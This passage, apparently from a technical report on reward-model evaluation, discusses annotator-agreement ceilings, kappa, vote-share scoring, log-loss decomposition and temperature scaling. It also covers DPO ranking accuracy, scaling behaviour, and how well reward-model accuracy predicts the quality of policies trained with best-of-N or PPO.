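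Zhu and colleagues give a second ceiling, 76.7%, which assumes that an ideal model is always right on unanimous and four-to-one pairs and guesses on the rest. This ceiling has a similar flaw. If the designers voted by tossing coins, nobody could predict their votes, but the same calculation would still give a ceiling of about 69%.

With five votes per pair, the splits contain enough information for a better comparison. If the designers are independent draws from one pool, the splits show to within about a point how often a sixth designer would match the majority of the five:

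| Panel's vote | Human reference in *TASTE* | Sixth designer | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 100% | 73% | 65.3% |
| 4–1 | 80% | 64% | 60.0% |
| 3–2 | 60% | 55% | 60.2% |
| All pairs | 74.1% | 62% | 61.1% |

Even on unanimous pairs, a sixth designer would disagree about a quarter of the time, because five designers sometimes agree by chance. Overall, the model is about as good as another designer, rather than 13 points worse. But a designer is a modest standard here, since any two agree on only 57.6% of pairs, about as often as people in a well-known survey agree on which of two kinds of sushi is better. A model that always picked the design most of the pool would prefer would score between 70% and 81%.

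### Split-half agreement

When an item has many votes, evaluators can divide them at random into two halves and check how often both halves favour the same answer. *UrbanAlign* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses this split-half agreement as a ceiling for comparisons of street photographs. Agreement ranged from 78% to 87% across six qualities, such as how safe or lively a street looks. On safety, the method matched people's choices on 81.6% of pairs, while split-half agreement was 81.8%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method has reached the ceiling.

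But each half is a noisy sample, so the two halves behave like two annotators. The ceiling for predicting one half is between 82% and 90%, and it is usually higher for a label based on all the votes. The 81.6% also excludes pairs that people judged equal. With those pairs included, accuracy on safety was 76.9%.

### Agreement corrected for chance

Some agreement would occur even if annotators ignored the answers. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for two annotators, adjusts for this:

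κ = (a − e) / (1 − e)

Here a is the observed agreement, and e is the agreement expected if each annotator kept the same mix of labels but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Fleiss' kappa extends the measure to more than two annotators.

When preference pairs appear in random order, each position should win about half the time, so e is 50% and kappa is 2a − 1. Lv and colleagues found 71.4% agreement, which gives 0.428, the Fleiss' kappa they report. The kappa therefore adds no information to the raw figure, though it makes topics easy to compare. It was 0.503 for law and regulation and 0.348 for the arts, which correspond to agreement of about 75% and 67%.

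Kappa becomes hard to interpret when one label dominates. Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *PairPref*, built a benchmark that tests when an AI assistant should act on a preference it has stored about a user. Two annotators checked a sample of its situations:

| Question | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Does the preference apply here? | 99.25% | 0.985 |
| Is the preference still valid? | 100% | undefined |
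| Is the request natural and answerable? | 97.75% | −0.010 |
| Do the two situations form a controlled pair? | 99.5% | 0 |

One annotator judged the request natural in 397 of 400 situations and the other in 394, and they never objected to the same situation. They therefore agreed on 97.75% of situations, slightly less than the 97.77% expected if each had said yes at random at the same rate. Kappa is near zero because the annotators did not agree on the exceptions. Both accepted nearly all the situations, so the low kappa is not evidence that the situations were bad. When they judged whether the preference applied, both answers were common, so high agreement also gave a high kappa.

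Preference data can run into the same problem if one side of each pair is usually better. Suppose a dataset always lists a strong model's answer first and a weak model's second. Each annotator prefers the strong model in 90% of pairs, and two annotators agree on 84%. Chance agreement is then 82%, and kappa is only 0.11. If the evaluator shuffles the order of the answers, the same votes give a kappa of 0.68. The 0.11 measures whether annotators agree on which pairs the weak model wins. The 0.68 measures whether they agree on which answer is better, which is more useful for judging a reward model's accuracy because the model's input doesn't identify which answer came from the strong model.

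Agreement depends on what counts as one judgement. The annotators in *PairPref* also marked which of four possible replies were acceptable. They agreed on 87.7% of individual replies but chose exactly the same set in only 62% of situations. Similarly, agreement on single pairs is not comparable with accuracy at finding the best of four answers.

### Is disagreement error or information?

All these ceilings limit a reward model's measured score, not its quality. In arguing for scoring direction, Sun and colleagues treat disagreement as error, assuming that there is a true order which annotators report imperfectly. This is plainly right when some annotators miss a sign error in a mathematical answer. A reward model that disagrees with the annotators may then be correct, and better labels, from experts or from a program that checks the answer, would fix the problem.

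In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that much annotator disagreement is not error. They sorted the causes of disagreement in MultiPref and another dataset with several labels per pair into ten categories. Some annotators had made mistakes. More often, the prompt left open what the user wanted, or annotators differed over length, format or other matters of style. Others disagreed about whether the assistant should have refused. Ordinary reward models tended to score one answer clearly higher on these pairs, much as they did on pairs with high agreement. An evaluator who treats the majority label as correct would reward such a model for strongly favoring the majority's choice.

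If annotators disagree because some make errors, averaging more votes brings the label closer to the truth, and training on the majority label is sensible. If they disagree because they want different things, the majority label discards information the developer may need, for example that the assistant should ask a question before answering. Asking the same annotators to judge some pairs again would help to distinguish the two cases. Annotators who disagree but repeat their choices probably hold different views, while those who change their choices were probably unsure or careless.

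Zhu and colleagues tried to distinguish noise from opposing tastes without repeated judgements. They counted cycles, in which a panel's majority prefers design A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random rankings by five people would produce a cycle on 21% of prompts. The actual rates ranged from 6% to 15%, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that the designers' choices reflect a weak common taste plus individual noise.

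However, cycle rates can be low even when designers fall into groups with opposing tastes. Suppose 60% of designers rank four designs in one order and 40% rank them in exactly the reverse order. Most of any five designers will share one of these orders, so their majority preferences will never form a cycle. Zhu and colleagues also found that one designer in each panel disagreed with the rest on most or all criteria. These designers may have had different tastes or taken less care.

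### Scoring against vote shares

If several people have judged each pair, an evaluator can compare the reward model's probability for an answer with that answer's share of the votes instead of with the majority choice. Suppose three of five annotators prefer answer A, and two reward models give A probabilities of 55% and 99%. Accuracy counts both as correct. Their squared errors against the vote share of 60% are 0.0025 and 0.152, so the model whose probability reflects the disagreement scores far better.

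The vote share is itself uncertain. With R votes on a pair, a true share p and a stated probability q, the average squared error is

(q − p)² + p(1 − p)/R

The second term does not depend on the reward model. With five votes and a true share of 60%, it is 0.048, so even a perfect model has an error well above zero. An evaluator can remove this term on average by subtracting v(1 − v)/(R − 1) from each pair's error, where v is the observed share. This works with as few as two votes per pair, but the correction for any single pair is then very rough.

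Some evaluators give more weight to pairs with high agreement, which brings back part of the problem. Zhu and colleagues do this in training. If the weight is the majority's share of five votes, a reward model that minimizes the weighted loss would predict a share of about 62% for a pair whose true share is 60%. The weighting therefore makes contested pairs look slightly more settled than they are.

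Vote shares are also useful for whole language models. Preference Proxy Evaluations has 16,038 votes from 6,120 people. Frick and colleagues argue that a set this large reduces the effect of noise in individual labels. The size does narrow the error bars, but it can't raise the accuracy ceiling, which is unknown if each pair has only one vote. An accuracy of 64% on these votes could therefore be close to the best possible score or far from it.

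For this reason, it helps that Frick and colleagues also use the reward model's choices to rank the 20 language models that wrote the answers, and compare this ranking with the one from human votes. Each pair of language models has about 84 votes, so much of the randomness in single votes averages out, and a good reward model can come close to a perfect correlation. However, a reward model might rank the language models correctly by recognizing their general style while misjudging many individual answers.

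For measuring accuracy alone, an annotation budget is better spent on more pairs than on several votes per pair. If the budget allows 1,000 votes, every pair has a true share of 80%, and the reward model's accuracy is 70%, then one vote on each of 1,000 pairs gives a standard error of about 1.4 points, while five votes on each of 200 pairs give about 2.0. A sensible compromise is to collect one vote on most pairs and a second vote on a random few hundred. With 300 such pairs, the agreement rate has a standard error of about 2.6 points, precise enough to give a rough range for the ceiling.

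### When the label depends on the user

Vote shares describe a population, and the one person an assistant is usually answering may disagree with the majority. Suppose 60% of users always want a short answer and 40% always want a long one. Two users drawn at random agree only 52% of the time. A reward model with no information about who is asking can score at most 60%, while one with that information could reach 100%. The ceiling therefore depends on the reward model's inputs as well as on the labels.

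Personalized RewardBench tests this with 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society. Each question comes with a list of what that user wanted from the answer. Ma and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash write one answer that met these wishes and another that avoided them. Human raters gave the preferred answers an average of 4.8 to 4.9 out of 5 for meeting the user's wishes, and the rejected ones less than 1.5.

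In the main test, the reward models received only the question and the answers. The best score in any subject area was 75.9%, again by Gemini 3 Flash. When Ma and colleagues also gave that model the list of wishes, it scored between 97.8% and 99.1%. They conclude that the labels are clear and that current reward models fail to infer what individual users want.

The near-perfect score shows that the labels are consistent with the lists. But the model that achieved it had also written the answers from those lists, and a reward model would rarely have such a list in practice. In the main test, the reward models had no information about the user. The gap of more than 20 points therefore reflects both a lack of information and a lack of ability.

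Ma and colleagues also tried giving reward models ten of the user's earlier posts. This generally lowered accuracy, probably because the models had never trained on such input. When a separate model first turned the posts into a list of the user's likely wishes, accuracy recovered and often exceeded the original score. Nobody knows how much an ideal model could learn from the posts, so the accuracy ceiling for this more realistic task is unknown.

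It is also unclear why the reward models do so much better than chance without knowing the user. Ma and colleagues suggest that many personal wishes overlap with what most people want, such as clear structure and practical advice. The models could also gain accuracy by choosing the generally better answer, since human raters scored the rejected answers as good but less helpful than the preferred ones. On the questions about society, the rejected answers averaged 4.30 for helpfulness, compared with 4.97 for the preferred answers.

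## How accuracy and loss move together and apart

Accuracy depends only on how the model orders the two answers in each pair, while log loss also depends on the size of each margin. Early in training the two usually improve together, because as the model learns to recognize better answers, it orders more pairs correctly and tends to widen its margins. Later, accuracy can stay flat or rise while the loss gets worse.

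### The same ranking at different scales

If a reward model ranks seven of ten held-out pairs correctly and the two scores in every pair differ by 1, each correct pair has a log loss of 0.313 and each wrong pair 1.313, for a mean of 0.613. Multiplying every score by five leaves accuracy at 70% but raises the loss on each wrong pair to about 5. The mean log loss rises to 1.51, more than twice the 0.693 of a model that assigns 50% to every pair.

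If all margins have the same size s and the accuracy is a, the log loss is

ln(1 + e^(−s)) + (1 − a) × s

The first term shrinks towards zero as the margins grow, while the second grows without limit. Their sum is lowest at s = ln(a / (1 − a)). For 70% accuracy, this is about 0.85, and the loss is 0.611. Once the margins exceed about 1.8, the loss is higher than it would be from guessing.

| Size of every margin | Log loss at 70% accuracy | Log loss at 80% accuracy |
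|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.624 | 0.574 |
| 0.85 | 0.611 | 0.526 |
| 1 | 0.613 | 0.513 |
| 2 | 0.727 | 0.527 |
| 5 | 1.507 | 1.007 |

A model with 80% accuracy and margins of 5 therefore has a higher loss than one with 70% accuracy and margins of 2.

When the margins differ in size, a low loss still guarantees some accuracy, but not much. Every wrongly ordered pair has a loss of at least ln 2, so the share of wrong pairs can't exceed the average loss divided by ln 2. A log loss of 0.1 guarantees an accuracy of about 86%, but one of 0.5, which would be good on noisy human labels, guarantees only about 28%.

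### Three parts of log loss

The loss can be high because the labels are noisy, because the model fails to tell pairs apart, or because it states the wrong probabilities. For each pair, let p be the share of annotators who would choose the first answer and q the probability the model gives to that answer. Among all pairs with the same q, let c be the average of p. The expected log loss is then the sum of three averages:

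log loss = H(p) + KL(p ‖ c) + KL(c ‖ q)

- H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) is the entropy of the label, which measures label noise. No model can remove it, so its average is the entropy floor of the dataset.
- KL(p ‖ c) is the cost of poor separation, that is, of giving the same probability to pairs on which annotators split differently.
- KL(c ‖ q) is the cost of miscalibration, the fault that expected calibration error also measures.

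Suppose annotators split 90 to 10 on half the pairs and 60 to 40 on the rest, and a reward model always gives the majority's choice a 90% probability. Its log loss is 0.65, of which 0.50 comes from label noise, 0.06 from not distinguishing the two kinds of pairs, and 0.09 from miscalibration. Its accuracy is 75%, the highest possible on these labels, but it could still lower its loss by 0.16 by learning which pairs are contested and giving the majority's choice 60% on those.

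Annotator agreement gives a rough estimate of the floor. If two independent annotators agree at a rate a, the entropy floor for single votes lies between

2(1 − a) ln 2 and H((1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2)

The annotators who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed 72.6% of the time, which puts the lowest achievable log loss on such labels between 0.38 and 0.45. It is 0.38 if annotators are either unanimous or evenly split on each pair, and 0.45 if they split in the same proportion on every pair. A reward model with a log loss of 0.55 on these labels is therefore only 0.10 to 0.17 above the best possible result.

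Thies and colleagues found that more accurate models tend to be better calibrated. Within a single training run, though, calibration can get worse while separation improves.

### Refitting the scale

An evaluator can measure how much of a high loss comes from scale alone by multiplying all the margins by one positive factor k, chosen to minimize log loss on held-out pairs. Researchers call this temperature scaling, with 1/k as the temperature. Accuracy stays the same, and the drop in loss is the part that came from the wrong scale.

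For the ten pairs with margins of 5, the best factor is about 0.17, and the loss falls from 1.51 to 0.611. For the original margins of 1, the best factor is 0.85, and the loss falls from 0.613 to 0.611. Refitting gives these two models the same loss because they differ only in scale. For the five pairs in the report's first example, the best factor is about 0.51, and the loss falls from 0.683 to 0.649. That is still close to 0.693, the loss when every margin is zero, so most of that model's loss comes from its ranking or from the labels. If the best factor is zero or negative, the margins contain no useful information about which answer people prefer.

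Even a single factor can fit the noise in a small sample, so the evaluator should choose k on one set of pairs and measure the loss on another. One factor also can't correct a model that is overconfident about mathematics and underconfident about conversation. Thies and colleagues illustrate the problem with weather forecasts. If a forecaster predicts a 30% chance of rain on two equally common kinds of day, and it rains on 20% of one kind and 40% of the other, the pooled forecasts look calibrated although both are wrong. In the formula above, this error counts as poor separation.

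*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) extends the refitting to writing style. They fit weights for the margin and for differences in length and in the number of lists, headers and bold passages. These extra terms differ from pair to pair, so they can change accuracy as well as loss, sometimes greatly. One of their models, with seven billion parameters, scored 62.5% on RewardBench's Chat Hard category before the correction and 81.3% after it. A scale factor alone would have left the score at 62.5%. The higher figure suggests that the model had learned something about content that its bias toward a certain style had masked, but a developer who uses the raw scores still gets the lower accuracy.

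### Reading a loss curve

A new scoring layer usually gives all answers similar scores, so the loss starts near 0.693. A much higher start means the untrained scores are already far apart. If the margins have random signs, the average loss is 0.813 when their size is 1 and 1.55 when it is 3.

During the first epoch (one full pass through the training data), the training loss comes from pairs the model has not seen before, so training and validation loss should fall together if both datasets come from the same source. In the second epoch, the training loss often drops further because the model has already seen the labels. Once the training loss falls below the entropy floor, the model must have memorized some labels, since only memorization could predict which way a contested vote went.

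The validation loss may then turn upward. The following made-up run uses margins of equal size to show how this can happen without any damage to the ranking:

| Point in training | Accuracy | Size of margins | Validation loss | Validation loss after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Middle of epoch 1 | 65% | 0.5 | 0.649 | 0.647 |
| End of epoch 1 | 70% | 1 | 0.613 | 0.611 |
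| End of epoch 2 | 71% | 2 | 0.707 | 0.602 |
| End of epoch 3 | 71% | 3 | 0.919 | 0.602 |

The second epoch slightly improved the ranking and doubled the scale, but a developer who looked only at the validation loss would conclude that it had ruined the model. If the refitted loss had also risen, scale alone would not have explained the problem, and the developer would have had reason to return to the earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the model).

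Sudden changes in loss are harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues trained a model with 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs in a single epoch. After about 12.6 million pairs, the training loss dropped abruptly while the gradients spiked. They call this a moment of epiphany and suggest that the model had found a more general representation of preferences. They may be right, but a single run can't rule out other causes, such as a change in the data at that point.

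An erratic curve can also reveal a faulty test set. Wang and colleagues noticed unusually volatile results on MBPP-Plus, the programming problems in Preference Proxy Evaluations, and examined the answers, which four language models had written. Claude 3 Haiku's correct answers were usually shorter than its incorrect ones. The correlation between length and correctness was −0.62 for Haiku, compared with −0.13 to 0.05 for the other three models. The researchers removed Haiku's answers from the test. Haiku's shorter correct answers probably also explain much of why always choosing the shorter answer would score about 69% on these problems.

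Accuracy can also fall because the pairs get harder. Bai and colleagues found that their preference models were less accurate on pairs where both answers had high scores. Good answers are harder to tell apart, the training data contained fewer of them, and two high-scoring answers tend to have similar scores. If a developer keeps refreshing the test set with answers from an improving policy, a falling accuracy curve doesn't necessarily mean that the reward model has got worse.

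### One epoch or several

Early projects, including InstructGPT in 2022, generally trained reward models for one epoch to avoid overfitting. Bai and colleagues did so in every phase of training. As a side benefit, their learning curves also showed roughly how accuracy depends on the amount of data.

A model can train on the same text several times in one epoch. If annotators rank nine answers to a prompt, each answer appears in eight pairs, so the model trains on it eight times in a single pass through the pairs.

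Malik and colleagues questioned the one-epoch rule when they trained reward models for *RewardBench 2*. They took the best model for each of eighteen combinations of base model and training data, and eight of these had trained for two epochs. Several reward models trained for more than one epoch also worked well in PPO. The count shows that a second epoch often doesn't harm accuracy, but not that two epochs are better than one, since it leaves out how many one-epoch and two-epoch models were compared. Validation loss could still have risen, because Malik and colleagues chose the best models by their benchmark scores, which depend almost entirely on how a model orders responses.

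Other results suggest that the right number of epochs depends on the data. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) trained for four epochs on a set of ethics tests because this improved performance, but for one epoch on comparisons of summaries. Most of the ethics questions had a single right answer, but the summaries did not. Repetition may be safer when the labels contain less noise to memorize, and it did no harm in Gao and colleagues' noise-free experiments. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned for at least two epochs on datasets of about 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 pairs, and kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss.

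A second epoch is therefore worth trying, especially on a small, clean dataset. The developer should judge it by accuracy and refitted loss, since the raw validation loss may rise because of a scale error that multiplying the rewards by a constant can fix.

### Choosing a checkpoint

Which curve should decide depends on what the developer will do with the scores:

| Use | Curve to follow |
|---|---|
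| Best-of-N | Accuracy at picking the best answer |
| Labelling new pairs for DPO | Pairwise accuracy |
| Policy-gradient training with a KL penalty | Refitted log loss, followed by a check of the trained policy |
| Stated probabilities or a fixed threshold | Log loss of the scores as the developer will use them |
| Starting point for further fine-tuning | Results after fine-tuning |

Accuracy is a noisy guide when neighbouring checkpoints perform similarly, because it changes only when a margin crosses zero. The refitted loss responds to every margin, so it can help to break ties. The refitted loss also suits training with a KL penalty, where multiplying all the scores by k has the same effect on the best policy as dividing β by k. Adjusting β can therefore correct a pure scale error, but not a poor ranking.

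Wang and colleagues found that the best checkpoint of their 72-billion-parameter preference model varied widely with the evaluation used. They had checkpoints choose the best of 256 answers that a small language model wrote to each prompt. A language model then judged the chosen answers in two automatic tests, Alpaca Eval and Arena Hard. Results on Alpaca Eval peaked after 0.6 million training pairs, while those on Arena Hard kept improving until 10 million. Accuracy on three sets of subjective preferences levelled off at around 3 million.

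They trace the difference to the judges' instructions. Arena Hard's judge is told to value concise answers, while Alpaca Eval's is asked only which output is best from a human perspective and favours long answers unless the scores are corrected for length. As training went on, the preference model chose shorter answers. The two tests therefore disagreed partly because they reward different answer lengths, and no loss curve could have shown which test was right.

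A model can also make progress that doesn't show in its loss curve and appears only after more training. Wang and colleagues took checkpoints after 5, 10 and 15 million training pairs and fine-tuned them on smaller sets of human preferences. Later checkpoints generally led to better final models, even though the loss on subjective tests had stopped falling long before. The gains were steadiest on tests with checked answers and fluctuated considerably on other tests.

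### How loss and accuracy change with model size and data

Large language models became predictable partly because their loss follows a power law, in which each tenfold increase in size or data cuts the loss by roughly the same percentage. Preference models can follow this pattern only for a while, despite researchers' hopes, because their loss can't fall below the entropy floor. Suppose the floor is 0.45 and each tenfold increase halves the distance to it. A loss that starts at 0.65 then falls to 0.55, 0.50 and 0.475. The curve flattens even though the model is still improving at a steady rate.

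In 2021, Askell and colleagues trained preference models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters on comparisons from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia. The loss fell with size, but the largest model did less well than the trend predicted. They suggested that too little data, the entropy of the labels, or poorly chosen training settings might explain the shortfall. The largest model still adapted to new tasks significantly better than the smaller ones. On smaller datasets, the loss sometimes followed a clean power law but often deviated from it.

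Bai and colleagues fitted a formula to accuracy instead. For comparisons of helpfulness,

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 ln(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 ln(D / 80,000)

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of comparisons. (They write "log", which this version takes to be the natural logarithm.) Ten times as many parameters would add 1.6 points and ten times as many comparisons 3.5 points. To reach 80%, a model with 100 billion parameters would need about 17 million comparisons. The formula can't hold indefinitely, since it would eventually pass the accuracy ceiling. Nor did it carry over to comparisons of summaries, where accuracy changed sharply between models with a few hundred million parameters and those with a few billion.

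WorldPM is a much larger test. Wang and colleagues took 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange, where the answer with more net votes counts as preferred, and trained models of three sizes. They then measured the log loss on twelve test sets from other sources. As the training data grew, the loss changed as follows:

| Kind of test | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
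| Adversarial: planted errors, off-topic or incomplete answers | falls | falls | falls |
| Objective: code, mathematics, knowledge, instructions | no useful improvement | falls slightly on two sets, rises on harder ones | falls on all six sets |
| Subjective: public votes, expert ratings, GPT-4's judgements | flat or rising | flat or rising | flat or rising |

The falling loss curves follow a power law. They all come from tests in which one answer is wrong or plainly flawed, so the labels contain little noise and the lowest achievable loss is small. Subjective labels raise that minimum, which could explain why a curve flattens but not why it rises.

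A growing scale is unlikely to be the only reason the loss rises here. When Wang and colleagues compared results with and without their correction for style, they refitted the weight on the margin in both cases, and more training data still didn't help on the subjective sets. Their explanation is that the model's preferences had moved away from the judges'. On held-out Stack Exchange pairs, the model soon reached 82% accuracy where people had preferred the longer answer, but only 57% where they had preferred the shorter one. Further training barely changed the first figure and slowly raised the second. The model was relying less on length, which lowers agreement with judges who like long answers.

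The correction for style partly supports this. It made little difference on the expert ratings but a large difference on the public votes and GPT-4's judgements, and with it the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion one on most of the subjective data. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unclear why more data didn't help even with the correction. One possible reason is that Stack Exchange voters, who mostly judge technical answers, value different things than people chatting with an assistant do.

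*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) also reports a power law, for reward models that learn to distinguish the answers of different policies. Given enough data, validation loss fell predictably as model size and computing power increased. This loss measures how well the models recognize policies, so the smooth curve doesn't show that agreement with human preferences improves just as smoothly.

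Returns on data may diminish even faster for the trained policy than for accuracy. In Bai and colleagues' formula, every tenfold increase in comparisons adds the same number of accuracy points. Under the law Aouad and colleagues proposed, each tenfold increase adds less to the attainable gold reward than the one before.

### When DPO loss falls but few rankings change

A DPO policy can also be evaluated by the share of pairs in which it gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this ranking accuracy. The accuracy RewardBench reports for DPO models depends instead on how much training has raised each answer's probability.

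A starting policy might give the rejected answer e^20 times the probability of the preferred one. Long answers can easily reach such a ratio, because a log-probability difference of 0.1 per token adds up to 20 over 200 tokens. Training with β = 0.1 until the DPO margin is 1 lowers the loss on this pair from 0.693 to 0.313, and the policy, used as a reward model, now orders the pair correctly. But the odds of the preferred answer have improved only by a factor of e^10, so the policy still gives the rejected answer about 22,000 times the probability of the preferred one.

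Chen and colleagues prove the general rule. If c is the logarithm of the starting ratio, the policy ranks the pair correctly only when its loss on that pair is at most

−ln σ(β × c)

In the example, this is 0.127. A separate reward model's loss doesn't include a starting policy, so the loss on a pair is below ln 2 exactly when the model ranks the pair correctly.

Chen and colleagues trained three language models, with up to seven billion parameters, on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and followed 1,000 of the training pairs. The loss fell steadily, but when the validation loss was at its lowest, the models had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs they had initially ranked in the wrong order. Training had mostly widened the margins of pairs that were already in the right order. Publicly available models trained with DPO or RLHF had ranking accuracies below 60% on common preference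 datasets. Bai and colleagues had seen a milder form of this gap in 2022, when their RLHF policy's probabilities ranked held-out pairs less accurately than their best preference models did.

The objective itself accounts for some of the shortfall. If 70% of annotators prefer an answer, the best margin is 0.85, and with β = 0.1 the ideal policy improves the odds by a factor of about 4,800, far too little to overturn a starting ratio of e^20. To allow for this, Chen and colleagues calculate the ranking accuracy that perfect training would reach. For Zephyr-7B-DPO, a public chat model, the median estimate across values of β was 98%, while the actual accuracy was 54%, with probabilities adjusted for length. The estimate may be too high, because it treats a unanimous vote as near certainty and a few annotators can agree by chance, but a gap of 44 points is still hard to dismiss.

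It is less clear that the gap matters, because a policy may never write either answer in a test pair, and the probability of a long text depends heavily on its length and wording. Chen and colleagues use ranking accuracy to study what training does, and don't recommend it as a measure of quality. They compare it with the win rate, which is how often a judge prefers the policy's new answers to those of another model.

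Early in DPO training, win rate and ranking accuracy rose together. Once the policy had moved far enough from its starting point, the win rate fell, even though ranking accuracy kept rising and the loss on the test pairs kept falling. Chen and colleagues suspect that widening the margins further had begun to damage the model's general ability to write. They saw this in one small model, with GPT-4 judging 500 answers, so the turning point may come elsewhere in other runs. But a developer who keeps the DPO checkpoint with the lowest test loss may be keeping one that writes worse answers than an earlier checkpoint, and would find this out only by comparing newly written answers.

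## Whether higher accuracy gives a better policy

Developers compare reward models by accuracy because training a policy on every candidate and keeping the best is rarely practical. This works only if more accurate reward models tend to produce better policies. Since 2024, researchers have tested this by optimizing policies with several reward models and comparing the results with each model's accuracy. The correlations they found range from strongly positive to strongly negative.

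An early study, *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), found that language models trained with moderately accurate reward models did better than those trained with the most accurate ones. The task was question answering, and the reward models covered relevance, factuality and completeness. Later studies used more reward models and more kinds of optimization, and found the same result in some settings but not in others.

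### What accuracy should be worth

A simple model gives a baseline for judging the experiments. Suppose the gold rewards of a policy's answers to one prompt follow a normal distribution, and the reward model's score is the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. The correlation r between the score and the gold reward is 1 when there is no noise and falls towards 0 as the noise grows.

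For two random answers, the difference in gold reward and the difference in score also have correlation r. After rescaling, they can be written as

gold difference = U, score difference = rU + √(1 − r²)V

where U and V are independent standard normal variables. Plotted on a plane, the point (U, V) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The gold difference is positive on one half of the plane and the score difference on another half, tilted by an angle of arccos(r). The two differences have opposite signs only in the two wedges between these halves, which together cover a share arccos(r)/π of all directions. The reward model orders every other pair correctly, so

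accuracy = 1 − arccos(r)/π = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

The same r determines how much best-of-N selection raises the gold reward. If the top score among N answers lies M standard deviations above the average score, its lead is M/r in units of the gold reward's standard deviation, because the scores have a standard deviation of 1/r in those units. On average, only a fraction r² of that lead reflects higher gold reward, and the rest is noise, so the selected answer's expected gain in gold reward is r² × M/r = rM. Selecting by the gold reward itself would gain M, so the reward model achieves a fraction r of the ideal gain for any N.

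| Accuracy | Share of the ideal gain kept (r) | Gain from best-of-16, in standard deviations | Share of a lead in score that is real (r²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 31% | 0.55 | 10% |
| 70% | 59% | 1.04 | 35% |
| 80% | 81% | 1.43 | 65% |
| 90% | 95% | 1.68 | 90% |
| 100% | 100% | 1.77 | 100% |

Even under these ideal conditions, extra accuracy helps less as reward models improve. Going from 60% to 70% accuracy adds 28 points to the share of the gain, while going from 80% to 90% adds 14.

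Wen and colleagues derive the same relation as an integral and solve it numerically. They plot accuracy against r² instead of r and find a nearly straight line.

The formula uses accuracy measured against the gold reward, not against noisy human votes. If each vote matches the gold order 75% of the time, a reward model with a true accuracy of 70% will match 60% of the votes, and one with a true accuracy of 80% will match 65%. A five-point gap on a benchmark of human votes can therefore correspond to keeping 81% of the ideal gain instead of 59%.

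### Ten reward models with flipped labels

The reward models that Wen and colleagues made by flipping labels allow a direct comparison with this baseline. All ten were built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which was also the policy, and were trained on about 105,000 preference pairs. With each model in turn as the gold reward, the researchers could rank the other nine by accuracy and by the normalised drop ratio, which is higher when less gold reward is lost.

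Accuracy on the original RewardBench pairs had a rank correlation of 0.75 with this ratio for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. The researchers also averaged the reciprocal rank of the policy from the most accurate reward model (1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third). The averages were 0.63 for best-of-N and 0.52 for PPO. Picking one of the nine reward models at random would average 0.31, so choosing the most accurate one is better than chance but often doesn't find the best.

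The test conditions favoured accuracy because random label flips resemble the independent noise of the simple model, and every reward model had the same starting point as the policy. Reward models from different developers also differ in their systematic errors, such as a bias toward long answers. The correlations are much less certain than 90 independent results would make them, because the 90 pairings of a gold model with a tested one involved only ten reward models.

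Even so, when Wen and colleagues plotted accuracy against the outcome of best-of-N, some reward models lay well away from the line the baseline predicts. The baseline also can't explain why the gold reward fell for nearly all the tested models when the gold model was trained on data with 15% of labels flipped. Some errors must have been more common among the highest-scoring answers than independent noise would allow.

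### Which test of accuracy predicts best

Wen and colleagues then varied the test to see what would improve the prediction. In one experiment they replaced the single pair for each prompt with five answers, which form ten pairs. The table gives the rank correlation of several measures with the normalised drop ratio.

| Measure | Best-of-N | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original RewardBench pairs | 0.75 | 0.61 |
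| Accuracy, two sampled answers per prompt | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Accuracy, five answers per prompt | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Chatterjee's ξ, a measure of rank correlation, five answers | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Expected calibration error, five answers | 0.17 | 0.06 |

More answers per prompt raised the correlation by only 0.02 to 0.03. The clearer benefit was that the correlation varied less between test sets, by less than 0.02 with five answers per prompt compared with about 0.04 to 0.05 with two. For a fixed total number of answers to score, having more answers per prompt was generally better than having more prompts, though the advantage shrank as the test set grew.

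Human comparisons cost more than scoring, so Wen and colleagues also simulated noisy annotators who sort the answers to each prompt by comparing two at a time. The result of one comparison often implies the result of another, so seven comparisons are enough to order all ten pairs of five answers. When the number of comparisons was fixed, more answers per prompt still helped predict best-of-N performance, but the pattern for PPO was different.

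The original RewardBench pairs predicted best-of-N results better than any of the measures on five answers. This weakens the case for always testing on the policy's own answers, and so does another experiment. In that experiment, accuracy on the Llama policy's answers had a correlation of 0.64 with best-of-N results, compared with 0.70 for answers from Vicuna, an older model. For PPO, the policy's own answers did best, at 0.65, but only by a small margin. The quality of the two answers in each pair mattered more. The most predictive pairs had a middling answer and a poor one for best-of-N, and a good answer and a middling one for PPO.

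The topic of the prompts also mattered, at least for best-of-N. Results on mathematics had a correlation of 0.61 with accuracy on mathematics, but only 0.24 with accuracy on code. Under PPO, even the correlation with accuracy on mathematics was only 0.15. Best-of-N handles each prompt separately, but PPO trains one network on all of them, so what the policy learns from other prompts can change how it does mathematics.

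Calibration error was nearly useless as a predictor. This is expected for best-of-N, which ignores the scale of the scores. For PPO, Wen and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero. Without the penalty, doubling every score leaves the best policy unchanged, so an overconfident reward model does no harm by exaggerating the differences between scores. Their experiment therefore doesn't show that calibration is irrelevant to PPO with a penalty.

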